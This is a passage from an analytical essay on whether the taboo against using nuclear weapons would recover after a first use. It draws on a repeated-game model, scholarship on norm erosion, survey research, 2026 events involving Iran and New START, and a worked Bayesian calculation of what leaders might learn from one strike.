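| Length of punishment | Condition for restraint | Smallest d | After a breach |
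|---|---|---|---|
| One period | d ≥ 1 | 1 | Restraint resumes in the second period, but only a perfectly patient state would have kept it to begin with |
| Two periods | d + d² ≥ 1 | 0.62 | Restraint resumes in the third period |
| Three periods | d + d² + d³ ≥ 1 | 0.54 | Restraint resumes in the fourth period |
| Permanent | d/(1 − d) ≥ 1 | 0.50 | Restraint never resumes |

If two states have a discount factor of 0.7, unbroken restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.7), or 10, to each of them. Breaking it is worth about 7.3 if the punishment is permanent and 9.6 if it lasts two periods. Both states would therefore hold back in either case, and someone who observed only the peace between them could not tell which punishment they expected. After a breach, states that expected permanent punishment would go on using nuclear weapons indefinitely, while states that expected the shorter punishment would stop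 after two periods.

So self-interest can sustain restraint with either aftermath, and predicting which one would follow requires knowing what response governments expect as well as knowing that they are self-interested. If each thinks the other will keep using nuclear weapons, it does better to keep using them too, because a payoff of 1 is more than 0. Each does better to stop if it thinks the other is ready to stop and that a further breach would bring more punishment. An obvious limit such as "no more" could help them expect the same thing.

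The punishments that best deter a first use also make it harder to recover from one. Permanent punishment deters even fairly impatient states, but it rules out a return to restraint. A shorter punishment allows recovery but deters only more patient states. After a breach, both sides would gain by forgiving it immediately, since each would receive a payoff of 3 instead of 1. But if a state expected immediate forgiveness, the threat of punishment would not deter it from the breach.

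The payoffs are invented, and a payoff of 1 makes mutual nuclear use look far too mild. Suppose the payoff is −5 instead. Each period of punishment then lowers the violator's payoff by 8, and a single period is enough to deter any state whose discount factor is at least 0.25. However, the victim would now receive −5 for firing back and 0 for doing nothing, so the attacker might doubt that the victim would fire back. Larkin and Goddard separate fear of damage from belief in the threat for much the same reason.

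In this game, restraint returns only after at least one period in which both sides use nuclear weapons. Real punishment could take other forms, including sanctions, isolation or military help for the victim. The same reasoning applies as long as the violator loses more from the punishment than it gained from the violation.

### Who could punish a great power

The two states in the game can hurt each other equally, but few states could do much to punish the United States, Russia or China, and a user that still had most of its arsenal could threaten anyone who tried. Quester puts such a user in its own category. The only guidance he can point to is Cold War writing on limited strategic war, which no one ever put into practice.

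Other governments might not want to punish a country that used nuclear weapons. American officials once assumed that foreigners would judge such use more harshly than Americans would. NSC-68, an influential American policy document from 1950 quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, though many would doubt that it was just. It predicted that the share of doubters would be higher abroad, particularly in Western Europe.

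Recent survey experiments in the United States and India suggest otherwise. According to an article in Lawfare, respondents read about a hypothetical case for using nuclear weapons, such as a war with Iran or a terrorist group's deeply buried atomic weapons laboratory. The researcher randomly varied which country carried out the strike. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried it out than when the respondents' own government did. Between 37 and 54 percent supported a strike by a foreign country.

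If governments followed these opinions, countries friendly to one that used nuclear weapons might do very little to punish it. But the surveys covered only two countries, and in their scenarios none of the targets had nuclear weapons and the attacker had a fairly sympathetic cause. The surveys are weaker evidence of how neutral countries would react, or how anyone would react to a strike on a city. Leaders may also have held back in the past because they expected foreign condemnation, whether or not they were right to expect it, and a first use would publicly test that expectation.

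*Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* (2015), a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, raises the further difficulty that reputational damage matters most to states that value their reputation. It attributes the tradition of non-use largely to a stable order that has kept most nuclear weapons in the hands of a few great powers, which deterred themselves. A government that already defies most of the world has less esteem to lose. If such a government were the next to use a nuclear weapon, other states might not be able to make an example of it through disapproval alone.

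These objections weaken the argument about reputation more than the argument about escalation. A government that attacks a nuclear-armed state or its ally risks retaliation whether or not anyone disapproves. Restraint would depend mainly on what others thought only if the target had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. Ukraine was such a target in 2022, and Washington's warnings to Moscow that year were an attempt to add a threat of outside action.

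Weak states also have some ways to punish a great power. They can withhold the political support that great powers compete for, and they can build nuclear weapons themselves, which the great powers have spent decades trying to prevent. Building the weapons would be a dangerous punishment because more governments could then use them. But the prospect of it gives even a very strong state a reason for restraint.

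Outsiders might not need to hurt the user much if they could keep it from gaining. In the game, anything that reduced the violator's payoff from 5 to 3 would remove the temptation, even if no punishment followed. Giving the victim weapons and money might do this in some wars, particularly if the user was trying to take territory. Such aid would help less if a nuclear strike had already destroyed the victim's army or persuaded its government to surrender.

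### Leaders who are losing

Even a severe punishment may not restrain a leader who expects to be gone before it comes. Paul thinks nuclear use is possible when a state has lost a large part of its territory, or when its leaders want to end a war before the enemy destroys their forces. Such leaders have little reason to worry about their country's standing in ten years. Suppose a leader has a discount factor of 0.9 but expects only a 50% chance of still being in power in the next period. If the leader doesn't care what happens after losing power, the effective discount factor is 0.45, which is below every figure in the table.

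Restraint is also harder to sustain when a state is losing, because it is worth less to that state. Suppose that holding back yields 0 in the current period instead of 3, and that payoffs in later periods are as usual. Breaking restraint then gains 5 immediately. A two-period punishment can reduce the leader's later payoffs by at most 4, so even a perfectly patient leader would use the weapon. Permanent punishment would still deter a leader whose discount factor was at least 0.71, but a leader close to defeat may well have a lower one.

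The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press use NATO's Cold War plans to explain what such a leader might hope to achieve. They write that NATO planned for nuclear strikes on Soviet forces at a point when it expected to be losing a conventional war. The strikes were meant to shock and frighten the Soviets into accepting a ceasefire, and NATO counted on caring more about the outcome than its enemy did. Critics objected that the Soviet Union would respond in kind and cancel any military advantage, but the strikes were not intended to change the balance of forces.

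The objection is strongest as an explanation of why a first use might happen. Whether restraint returns depends on all the other nuclear states, and most of them would not be losing a war for survival at the time. They would learn little from a collapsing government's last resort about whether nuclear weapons could help them in an ordinary conflict, and they would still face the same risks of retaliation.

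Governments might, however, return to a narrower restraint than before. They could come to accept nuclear use by a state facing ruin, because any nuclear state can imagine itself in that position. *Taboo or tradition?* already describes a tradition that only partially restrains states from using the weapons for anything beyond their own survival. An open precedent would make the exception for survival much more definite, and leaders would have an incentive to describe lesser defeats as threats to national survival.

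The ceasefire that Quester hopes for could create the same incentive. If a losing state used one nuclear weapon and its enemy was so shocked that it stopped advancing, the war would end without further nuclear use, but the losing state would also get what it wanted. Outside governments would be trying both to stop the killing at once and to prevent the user from keeping its gains. They might have to accept the ceasefire first and then use sanctions or a demand for withdrawal to undo those gains, when many people would be relieved that the war was over and reluctant to risk restarting it.

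## The case that a moral norm can survive being broken

Some scholars who accept that the nuclear taboo is real doubt that a first use would start a cascade. They expect most governments to keep treating nuclear use as a crime, even if the first user gained from it. Quester's hopes, by contrast, depend largely on the first user losing. Tannenwald also thinks the taboo is real, but she fears that the society of states is too small to contain a violation.

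### What a violation can't disprove

A nuclear strike would end the record of non-use without refuting the belief that nuclear use is wrong. People commit murder every day, and nobody takes this as evidence that murder is allowed. In 1986, the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued similarly that one violation does not refute an international norm, and that even many may not. To tell whether the norm still binds, one has to look at how the violator explains itself and how others respond.

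The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly that year in Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting armed rebels. The judges said that if a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, the state confirms the rule more than it weakens it.

A government that broke the norm by using a nuclear weapon might deny responsibility. That would be hard after a missile strike but easier in a scenario that the Johns Hopkins APL workshop considered, in which a crude bomb explodes in Mobile, Alabama, and American intelligence traces its material to North Korea. A government accused of this would almost certainly deny it, which it would have no need to do if everyone found such an attack acceptable. Most governments that used a nuclear weapon, though, would have to defend their decision, and some defenses would damage the norm much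 more than others.

| What the user might claim | What the claim concedes | What follows if other states accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else did it | Nuclear use is wrong | The norm stands, though the culprit may escape punishment |
| The country was about to be destroyed | Nuclear use is wrong except in extremity | A narrower norm, with an exception for survival |
| The weapon was small and killed only soldiers | Indiscriminate nuclear use is wrong | Little remains beyond the existing protection of civilians |
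| It is a weapon like any other | Nothing | The norm is dead |

Only the first claim leaves the norm uncontested. The claim about survival would have some legal support, because in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether nuclear use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

A norm can also survive without restraining anyone very much. Hardly any government openly defends torture, yet many practice it in secret, and people still judge governments by the prohibition. The norm against nuclear use is less likely to survive in this form, since a government can rarely hide a nuclear strike. It would have to either forgo using the weapons or justify their use in public, and a public justification would endanger the norm more than a secret violation would.

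### Fear after an attack

The German political scientist Frank Sauer makes this case in an essay for the Johns Hopkins APL workshop. He imagines a North Korean nuclear attack on the American mainland or on a territory such as Guam. In his view, a norm erodes only when someone contests it and others come to find the violation acceptable. He thinks the chemical attacks in Syria broke the norm against chemical weapons without eroding it, and he expects the nuclear taboo to fare similarly at first.

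Sauer's other reason for expecting the taboo to survive is fear. He argues that deterrence and the taboo are both ways of managing "Atomic Anxiety", his term for the collective, visceral fear of mass death in a nuclear war. Deterrence uses that fear against an opponent, while the taboo forms when people's own fear hardens into a conviction that nobody may use the weapons. If a nuclear attack came after more than seventy years without one, Sauer expects that this fear would "run rampant" around the world and immediately strengthen the taboo. Deterrence would weaken, because the threat of retaliation would have just failed to prevent an attack.

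The history after 1945 gives this argument only partial support. Sauer quotes the broadcaster Edward Murrow, who said three days after Nagasaki that victory had seldom left the winners so uncertain and afraid. The United States was then the only country with the bomb. But the taboo took at least another decade to form, so fear alone did not produce it.

Sauer largely concedes this. He says that anxiety makes the taboo possible without causing it, and that people can manage the same fear in other ways, as they once did through civil defense. After a first use, a frightened public might demand missile defenses or a nuclear arsenal of its own. Sauer notes that fear leads some people to flee and others to fight. He also limits his forecast to the immediate aftermath, since he thinks an American nuclear response could begin to erode the norm by making nuclear use thinkable again for "civilized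 nations."

A small strike might even reduce the fear of nuclear weapons. Many people associate them with the end of the world. If a low-yield weapon killed several hundred soldiers in a desert and life elsewhere went on as before, some would conclude they had been too afraid. Sauer's scenario, an attack on American territory, is much more favorable to his argument than this one.

On the other hand, fear may already be fading for lack of a reminder. Tannenwald told the workshop that "nuclear forgetting" might explain some of the weakening she saw in public opinion. The organizers mention, without endorsing it, the counterargument that a taboo may need an occasional violation to keep people aware of the horror. Nobody would choose to maintain a norm this way, but the argument is a reason to think that the memory of a first use could help sustain the taboo, as the memory of Hiroshima does now.

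### Norms that support one another

The scholars Jeffrey Lantis and Carmen Wunderlich think it is a mistake to study the taboo in isolation. They define a norm cluster as a collection of "similarly aligned norms or principles at the center of a regime." A regime is the set of rules and institutions that governs an area of international life. In a summary of their work for the Johns Hopkins APL workshop, Lantis places the taboo in the cluster around the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's text does not mention non-use, but he says the norm was the treaty's original inspiration and has always been implicit in it.

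The cluster also includes promises not to use nuclear weapons first, zones whose members have agreed to keep them out, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans them for the states that join. Nuclear states also have launch procedures and electronic locks on their weapons. All of this would still exist the day after a first use. Governments that wanted to condemn the attack could cite legal texts and speak at regular meetings, and a government that wanted to abandon restraint would have more than one commitment to get out of. Lantis therefore expects the cluster to survive a North Korean violation, and he thinks the violation might even lead states to strengthen their commitments to non-proliferation and disarmament.

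Lantis and Wunderlich tested this against two periods in which American governments challenged the norm. The first was George W. Bush's presidency, with its war on terror and its plans to modernize the arsenal. The second was Donald Trump's first term, including his confrontation with North Korea and his administration's 2018 nuclear strategy. The taboo persisted through both. The cases show that the cluster can withstand a challenge from a powerful state, but they cannot show how well it would survive an actual breach, because nobody used a nuclear weapon in either period.

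The cluster also has the least influence on some of the states that might use nuclear weapons next. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. The texts affect these governments mostly through pressure from others. That may be enough to support Lantis's argument about how the rest of the world would react, but it offers little reassurance about India and Pakistan, each of which might be deciding whether to follow a precedent.

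Connections between norms can also spread damage. The Republic of Agora warned that the collapse of one nuclear norm could bring down others, and says regional conflicts make these "reverse cascades" worse. It notes that Russia suspended its participation in arms control agreements, including the New START treaty, in the same period as its invasion of Ukraine. On this view, a government decides whether to follow a norm partly based on the threats from its neighbors, and a global treaty that is working may not reassure it much.

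Several parts of the cluster have weakened or expired. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf 2026) reports that New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without any legally binding limits on their nuclear forces. That spring, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to reach consensus at their review conference for the third time in a row. Still, *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams 2026) counts both the taboo and the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the pillars of the nuclear order that remain intact. This could mean that the taboo does not depend much on the rest of the cluster, in which case the cluster would also do less to help it survive being broken.

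### How norms die

Norms do sometimes disappear, and *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), by the political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, tries to explain how. No world authority enforces international norms, so a violation goes unpunished unless other states act. If they do not, more states see that they can violate the norm with little consequence, and violations spread. How fast this happens depends on how precise the norm is and how quickly conditions around it are changing. Sometimes a competing norm replaces the old one.

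In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish two ways states may contest a norm. States may argue about whether it applies to a particular case, or they may argue that the norm itself is wrong. Arguments about application are normal and can strengthen a norm, because the parties have to accept it to argue about its meaning. Widespread attacks on its validity are much more dangerous. Disputes about application can turn into disputes about validity if they go unsettled for long enough.

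Applied to nuclear weapons, this research suggests the taboo would be in serious danger after a first use if some of the following were true.

- Most governments said little and imposed no penalty, so that others expected to get away with the same thing.
- Powerful states defended the strike as right, or dropped their own commitment to non-use.
- Governments kept finding new exceptions, each reasonable enough by itself, until few cases remained in which the norm applied.
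- A plausible replacement was available, such as a rule that permitted small nuclear strikes on military targets.

The silence of other governments is a problem for Sauer's claim that norms erode only through contestation. A government that quietly renews a trade deal with the first user helps to show that breaking the norm has few consequences, without denying that nuclear use is wrong. Sauer could reasonably answer that prolonged silence amounts to acceptance, but that broadens "contestation" considerably and makes the claim harder to test, because almost any decline in the norm could then count as contestation after the fact.

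His distinction is still useful for forecasting because it implies that the number of nuclear explosions matters less than how the rest of the world responds to them. The threshold model assumed the opposite, since each state counted how many others had used nuclear weapons. If governments that believe in the taboo counted only the uses that most of the world had come to accept, the count after a widely condemned first use would be zero, and no state would follow unless it had already been willing to act without a precedent.

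In a commentary on the spread of nuclear weapons, Uppsala University (2026) draws the lesson from research on norm survival that condemnation needs people to organize it. It stresses that states without nuclear weapons have an important part to play when others challenge a norm. There are more than 180 such states, which somewhat answers Tannenwald's worry about a small society, because the states that could judge a nuclear use far outnumber the nine that could repeat it.

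### When the forbidden act feels tragic

The argument so far has been about onlookers. A leader deciding whether to launch a second nuclear strike also has a conscience, but research in psychology suggests that the taboo may not influence it when restraint is most needed.

Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for things that people refuse to trade for money or convenience. In a study published in 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation to save a boy's life and spending the money on other hospital needs. Weighing a life against money seemed forbidden, and participants thought badly of the administrator for deliberating at length, even if he chose to save the boy. Other participants read that he could save only one of two boys. That choice seemed tragic, and they thought better of him if he took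 a long time to make it.

Nuclear use can take either form. A president who considered destroying a city to win a war more cheaply would be making the forbidden kind of trade. A president who considered it to save his own soldiers, or his country, would be weighing one sacred value against another, and might see it as a terrible duty. Harry Truman later defended the bombing of Hiroshima by pointing to the American lives he believed it had saved. If the first user justified its strike this way, other leaders could still find nuclear use abhorrent and yet imagine ordering it themselves.

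American opinion seems to shift in this way. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, which Tannenwald cited at the Johns Hopkins APL workshop, 60 percent of Americans approved of killing two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. Protecting some of their own people was enough for these respondents, even though the survival of the United States was not at stake.

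The best reply is that someone who considers an act tragic still believes in the rule against it. People facing a tragic choice look for alternatives, want to know that none would have worked, and usually accept that they owe others an explanation. A leader who thinks this way is less likely to use a nuclear weapon than one who regards it as ordinary artillery. Most conflicts also do not force such a choice. A government that wants a piece of disputed territory would have trouble presenting a nuclear strike as the only way to save its people, and neutral governments would have no reason to accept that claim.

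This reply is more convincing about how the world would judge a first use than about the leader's own restraint. The number of soldiers in the Iran survey suggests that fairly few lives at risk can be enough to make a nuclear strike seem a tragic choice, and leaders at war can nearly always find lives to weigh against the enemy's. A first use could reduce the number needed further if the public in the country responsible came to see it as a painful necessity. Restraint would then depend more on the condemnation a leader expected from abroad.

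Other survey evidence is more encouraging. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that Americans with military training were more likely than the general public to mention the danger of undermining the norm against nuclear use. The public worried more about mass starvation, fire and radiation. The lead researcher, Charli Carpenter, thinks the initial findings challenge claims that the taboo is eroding. People who give such reasons have at least thought about what a nuclear strike would do, but they too were answering a hypothetical question.

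In the United States, the president alone can decide to use nuclear weapons. Slovic and McDermott (2026) warn in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise nuclear use. Whether or not they are right about him, a norm that most citizens and officials share may not restrain a president who does not share it.

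### Is the norm contested now?

If contestation destroys norms, the condition of the taboo before a first use matters a great deal. A government that threatens nuclear use implies that it could justify carrying out the threat, and other governments can reject that claim or leave it unchallenged.

States have made nuclear threats since the arms race began. *‘All Options Are on the Table’*, a study of whether such threats are legal, gives the example of Soviet threats against Britain, France and Israel during the 1956 Suez crisis, and finds no straightforward answer to the legal question. Tannenwald told the Johns Hopkins APL workshop that the taboo had made threats more politically damaging to the states making them, and that threats had become rarer over time until a recent revival. In 2010 the leaders of the United States and India jointly affirmed their support for the norm of non-use.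 In 2019 India threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Trump did not publicly condemn the threat.

Russia's threats during its 2022 invasion of Ukraine drew a much stronger response. That June the members of the 2017 treaty condemned "any and all nuclear threats," explicit or implicit, as Common Dreams reported in *Amid Putin's Saber-Rattling, 65 Nations Condemn Any and All Nuclear Threats* (2022). At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that summer, member states condemned specific threats by a fellow member for the first time in the treaty's history, according to the European Leadership Network. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, the United States and China, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible."

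These governments did not all mean the same thing. The review conference could not agree on language about nuclear threats in general. Washington distinguished Russia's "irresponsible" threats from its own signaling, which it called defensive. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, criticized that distinction. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this was a dispute about application. Nearly everyone accepted that some nuclear threats were wrong, but the nuclear states and their allies wanted an exception for deterrence.

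On April 7, 2026, U.S. President Donald Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again" unless Iran agreed by 8 p.m. to a deal that included reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran had choked off shipping through the strait. Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues (2026), in *Trump warns a 'whole civilization will die tonight'*, reported that he had also threatened to destroy all of Iran's power plants and bridges. He did not mention nuclear weapons.

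Observers disagreed about whether he meant them.

- Von Hippel and Mousavian (2026), in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, call the post "a barely veiled threat of a massive nuclear attack on Iran's cities."
- The Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026) leaves the question open, but adds that no other American weapon could destroy a civilization in a day.
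- Squassoni (2026), in *Nuclear costs of the Iran War*, reports that the post alarmed many nuclear experts. She considers the threat empty and possibly a ruse to dramatize the coming ceasefire.

The White House did little to settle whether the threat was nuclear. When a reporter asked, the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, answered that "only the President knows where things stand and what he will do," according to Peace and Health Blog's *Was Trump’s nuclear threat serious?* (2026). The White House issued a scornful denial on social media that day, but it was responding to a claim about remarks by Vice President JD Vance, who had said that American forces had tools they had not yet decided to use (AFP, *White House denies considering nuclear strikes on Iran*).

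Trump backed away the same evening and announced a two-week ceasefire. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*, reports that on April 23 he ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iran and said that "a nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody." This is about as plain a statement of the norm as any president has made. But in the same answer he said he had no need of the weapons because the United States had already "decimated" Iran by conventional means, so it is hard to know how much of his restraint came from principle.

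The international reaction was broad, but much of it was not about nuclear weapons. Pope Leo XIV criticized the threat. The French foreign minister and the UN secretary-general objected that the laws of war forbid attacks on civilian infrastructure, and Amnesty International (2026) cited the same laws. These were sensible responses to an ambiguous threat that definitely covered power plants, but an appeal to the protection of civilians would work less well against a threat to strike an isolated military base. Uppsala University suggests that linking nuclear norms to the protection of civilians may help them survive, since the public cares about it. The risk is that governments get used to objecting only to the number of deaths and stop condemning the use of nuclear weapons in itself.

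Governments also have reason to be careful about what they call a nuclear threat. Perkovich (2026) warns that applying the label too readily spreads fear, weakens the will to resist aggression, and may lead people to stop paying attention before a serious threat arrives. Dismissing every threat as a bluff is dangerous too. Overlooking a threat may harm the taboo more than overusing the label, because silence can look like acceptance.

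UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has begun to study reactions to nuclear threats as a separate subject. It scheduled a presentation of preliminary results, *Nuclear threats are inadmissible* (2026), for November at the first review conference of the 2017 treaty.

Governments are moving in opposite directions. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts a growing majority of states that reject nuclear weapons and 42 that are giving them a larger role in national defense. The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. A state can rely more on nuclear weapons without directly denying that using them is wrong, but it then has more reason to argue for exceptions. The states that are relying more on them include every one that could carry out a second use.

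Woolf, a nuclear policy analyst at the Atlantic Council, wrote in July 2026 that the lack of arms control talks had increased concern about the "fading relevance" of nuclear norms. She describes the norm of non-use as reserving nuclear weapons for "only the most extreme circumstances," so a desperate government could claim that its case qualifies. She recommends that the nuclear states begin by reissuing their past statements about the dangers of unrestrained competition. The best known is that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in repeating it in January 2022, then invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, using nuclear threats to deter outside intervention.

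## Whether the first use is seen to have paid

People who forecast a cascade and people who forecast a return to restraint are often imagining different events. Schelling feared a strike that would make nuclear weapons look effective, while Quester's hope depends on the user losing what it was fighting for. Most governments would be watching a war they were not fighting in, and the lessons they drew would depend on the details of the strike and on whether the user seemed to gain from it.

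### Which details would matter

Quester sorts possible first uses by "differences that make a difference," and Fitzpatrick asks who used the weapon, on what, where and why. The table combines their main points.

| Feature | Makes nuclear use look more acceptable or useful | Makes it look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Troops, a warship or a bunker | A city |
| Deaths | Few, and nearly all soldiers | Huge numbers of civilians |
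| Yield | A small, accurate weapon | A weapon that devastates a wide area |
| User | An ally, or a government with many sympathizers abroad | A pariah, or a great power attacking a much weaker state |
| Victim | A government that many others consider guilty of something | A country that most people see as innocent |
| Provocation | An attack that threatened the user's survival | None, or resistance to the user's own aggression |
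| Result | The enemy stopped or gave up | The user lost anyway |

The number of deaths can be a poor guide to the damage. Fitzpatrick mentions that a weapon exploded high in the atmosphere might kill nobody directly but would wreck satellites and the electronics that modern life depends on. He would describe a demonstration shot that hurt no one as eroding the taboo more than breaching it.

The victim's history would also affect the reaction. Quester expects the world to denounce almost any North Korean nuclear attack, but most vehemently one on Japan, because Japan would be suffering nuclear attack again. At the other extreme, he thinks the world might well applaud if a warhead burrowed into the ground and destroyed a terrorist group's bunker, preventing an attack with weapons of mass destruction on a major city.

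The effect on restraint would also depend on whether a government had chosen to use the weapon. Fitzpatrick expects that after an accident, states would see nuclear weapons as a hazard and help each other secure them. He considers a terrorist bomb the most plausible first use, and thinks it would damage the taboo less than a government's attack because nobody expects terrorists to observe the taboo. But he makes an exception if the terrorists gained something a state would also want.

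Finally, Quester distinguishes a single explosion that looks like an aberration from one that comes with a threat of more. Other governments might stay fairly calm after an apparent aberration. If more strikes were threatened, they would have to act before they knew how the war would end, and might move their own weapons forward without waiting to learn whether the first strike had worked.

The features that make a strike easier to forgive can also make it more attractive to copy. Fitzpatrick thinks a state that used a nuclear weapon as a true last resort against destruction would provoke less revulsion, but that other countries would then rely more on nuclear deterrence. Low yield has a similar drawback. Nuclear weapons deter because the damage far exceeds anything an aggressor could gain, so a strike not much worse than a conventional one might make them less frightening. He accepts that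 the opposite could happen, since a state that had used a small weapon might seem readier to use a large one.

### A small strike that works and a large one that fails

Suppose a state losing a war on its own territory fires one low-yield nuclear weapon at an armored column in open country, killing 600 soldiers. The invader halts, and two days later both sides accept a ceasefire that leaves the defender in control of its capital.

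Suppose the same state instead destroys one of the invader's cities, killing 80,000 people. The invader fights on with more foreign help. The state that used the weapon loses the war, and its government falls.

Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, finds little evidence that any country's policymakers have considered nuclear use an attractive option in the wars and crises since 1945. One reason he gives is that the weapons are unsuited to most political goals. Governments can usually achieve those goals by other means, and where they can't, a nuclear strike would do little better. A strike that killed 600 enemy soldiers and saved a capital would be a clear counterexample, and military planners elsewhere would learn something new from it. If a country destroyed a city and still lost the war, that would confirm what most leaders already believe.

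Each account of restraint would be harder to defend after the small strike than after the destruction of the city. Fitzpatrick writes that a user achieving its objectives, such as protecting its territory, would undermine the prudential basis for non-use. Those who believe in the taboo would still object, but they would have to explain to a relieved public why 600 dead soldiers were worse than the thousands who might have died if the war had gone on. After the destruction of the city, prudence and morality would both count against nuclear use.

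The harder case is a government that destroys a city and then wins. One of Quester's categories is a highly destructive strike that the world is inclined to accept. He calls it a candidate for our worst fear because it would encourage other regimes to acquire and use nuclear weapons.

August 1945 is the nearest example of a first use that was seen to succeed. The United States destroyed two cities, the war ended within days, and most Americans approved. Fitzpatrick thinks Stalin would probably have wanted the bomb anyway, but that without Hiroshima and Nagasaki the Soviet program might have moved more slowly and other countries would have had less reason to want nuclear weapons. The bombings were widely believed to have won the war, and they encouraged other governments to acquire nuclear weapons, but no government has used one in an attack since. This counts against the idea that success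 alone would start a cascade of nuclear use, although for the first four years only the United States could have used the bomb again.

Opinions about whether a strike benefited its user can also differ and change over time. If a ceasefire followed, it might have come anyway, but the user would have every reason to credit the weapon, while its enemies would deny that it had mattered. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a 2017 paper by Sagan and Valentino, cites polls showing that American approval of Truman's decision has fallen significantly since 1945. Such a slow reassessment would come too late to influence governments that had to decide in the first year or two.

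### How far one result should move a leader

A simple calculation shows roughly how much a leader could reasonably learn from a single case. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that limited nuclear use generally works. Any given use succeeds 80% of the time if that view is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

Imagine 1,000 leaders in this position, each watching a different first use. The view is true for 100 of them, and 80 of those see a success. It is false for the other 900, and 180 of those see a success anyway. So 260 leaders see a success, and the view is true for 80 of them, or about 31%. The other 740 see a failure, and the view is true for 20 of them, or about 3%. A leader who reasons well should therefore raise the 10% to about 31% after one success, or lower it to about 3% after one failure.

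The leader also wants to know how likely their own strike is to succeed, and whether that chance is worth taking. A leader who cares only about expected results would strike if the gain from success times its probability exceeded the loss from failure times its probability. At the start the strike has a 26% chance of success, so the gain would have to be more than 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, times the loss.

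| What the leader has seen | Belief that limited use generally works | Chance that the leader's own strike would succeed | Gain needed, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use | 10% | 26% | 2.8 |
| One failure | 3% | 22% | 3.6 |
| One success | 31% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Two successes | 64% | 58% | 0.7 |

After one success, the leader still thinks that limited use probably doesn't work in general and that a strike would probably fail. But the gain needed to justify the risk has fallen by almost half. That could be enough to tempt a leader in serious trouble, and a second success would tempt many who aren't in serious trouble.

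A failure changes this leader's estimate much less, because the leader already expected failure. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a disastrous first use would teach the world a lesson, since it would mostly change the minds of leaders who had been inclined to believe in limited nuclear war. A leader whose estimate started at 50% would fall to 20% after a failure and rise to 80% after a success.

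Leaders might also have good reason to discount a success, because the first user would probably have waited for an unusually favorable opportunity, such as an isolated army and an enemy that could not fire back. If a strike in those conditions would succeed half the time even when limited use generally fails, one success raises the leader's belief that limited use generally works only from 10% to about 15%. Other governments could learn even less from a success whose circumstances looked more unusual.

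The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success. It also leaves out morality. A leader who thinks nuclear use is a crime might accept that it works more often than expected and still refuse. Success could weaken that refusal only by changing the leader's mind about what was right or bringing a less scrupulous successor to power.

### The treaty, deterrence and disarmament

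States without nuclear weapons would also learn from the strike. Fitzpatrick says the collapse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of the easier consequences to imagine, but he does not consider it inevitable. He expects two opposite reactions, probably at the same time, and thinks which one prevailed would depend on the circumstances.

One reaction to a first use would be to rely more on nuclear weapons. North Vietnam, Argentina and China (in Korea) all fought nuclear powers, probably assuming that the other side would not use its bombs. A first use would end that assumption and so make other countries' nuclear threats more believable, even if it happened because deterrence had failed. States that felt vulnerable would have more reason to want nuclear weapons of their own, especially if a nuclear ally had broken a promise to protect the victim. Arms control agreements might come to look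 useless.

The other reaction would be a demand to get rid of the weapons. Fitzpatrick expects this to be strongest in Japan and most of Europe, after people everywhere had seen the devastation on television. He thinks members of the treaty might hold a special meeting to make stricter inspections mandatory. Governments might also ban making highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for bombs, even for civilian purposes. The United States and Russia might finally make deep cuts to their arsenals. Some measures would depend on who had used the weapon. A general promise never to use nuclear weapons first would have wide support, unless the user was China or India, which have already made that promise.

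History gives some support to the first reaction. Fitzpatrick notes that the United Nations began discussing the elimination of atomic weapons in January 1946, but that serious arms control came only when the arms race was well under way. He hesitates to rely on this because in 1945 there was no treaty that a nuclear attack could damage or that could help contain the results.

Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived would depend on why states belong to it. If they see it as a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, it requires good behavior from the nuclear states. An attack by one of the five recognized nuclear powers on a state without the weapons would then destroy the basis of the bargain, and Fitzpatrick expects the revolt to be strongest if the attack had racial or religious overtones. But states may belong mainly because each is safer without nuclear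 weapons as long as nearly all the others also go without them. In that case, he argues, the treaty would survive and might become stronger.

The second motive seems more durable, since it doesn't require anyone to forgive the user. But a state's safety depends mostly on its neighbors. Fitzpatrick doubts that Sweden or Switzerland would revive the nuclear weapons programs they abandoned around 1970, whatever happened elsewhere. He is much less confident about the Middle East, where several governments have broken their promises under the treaty and others worry about keeping up with Iran. The treaty could fail in the region where the strike took place even if nearly all its members stayed in it.

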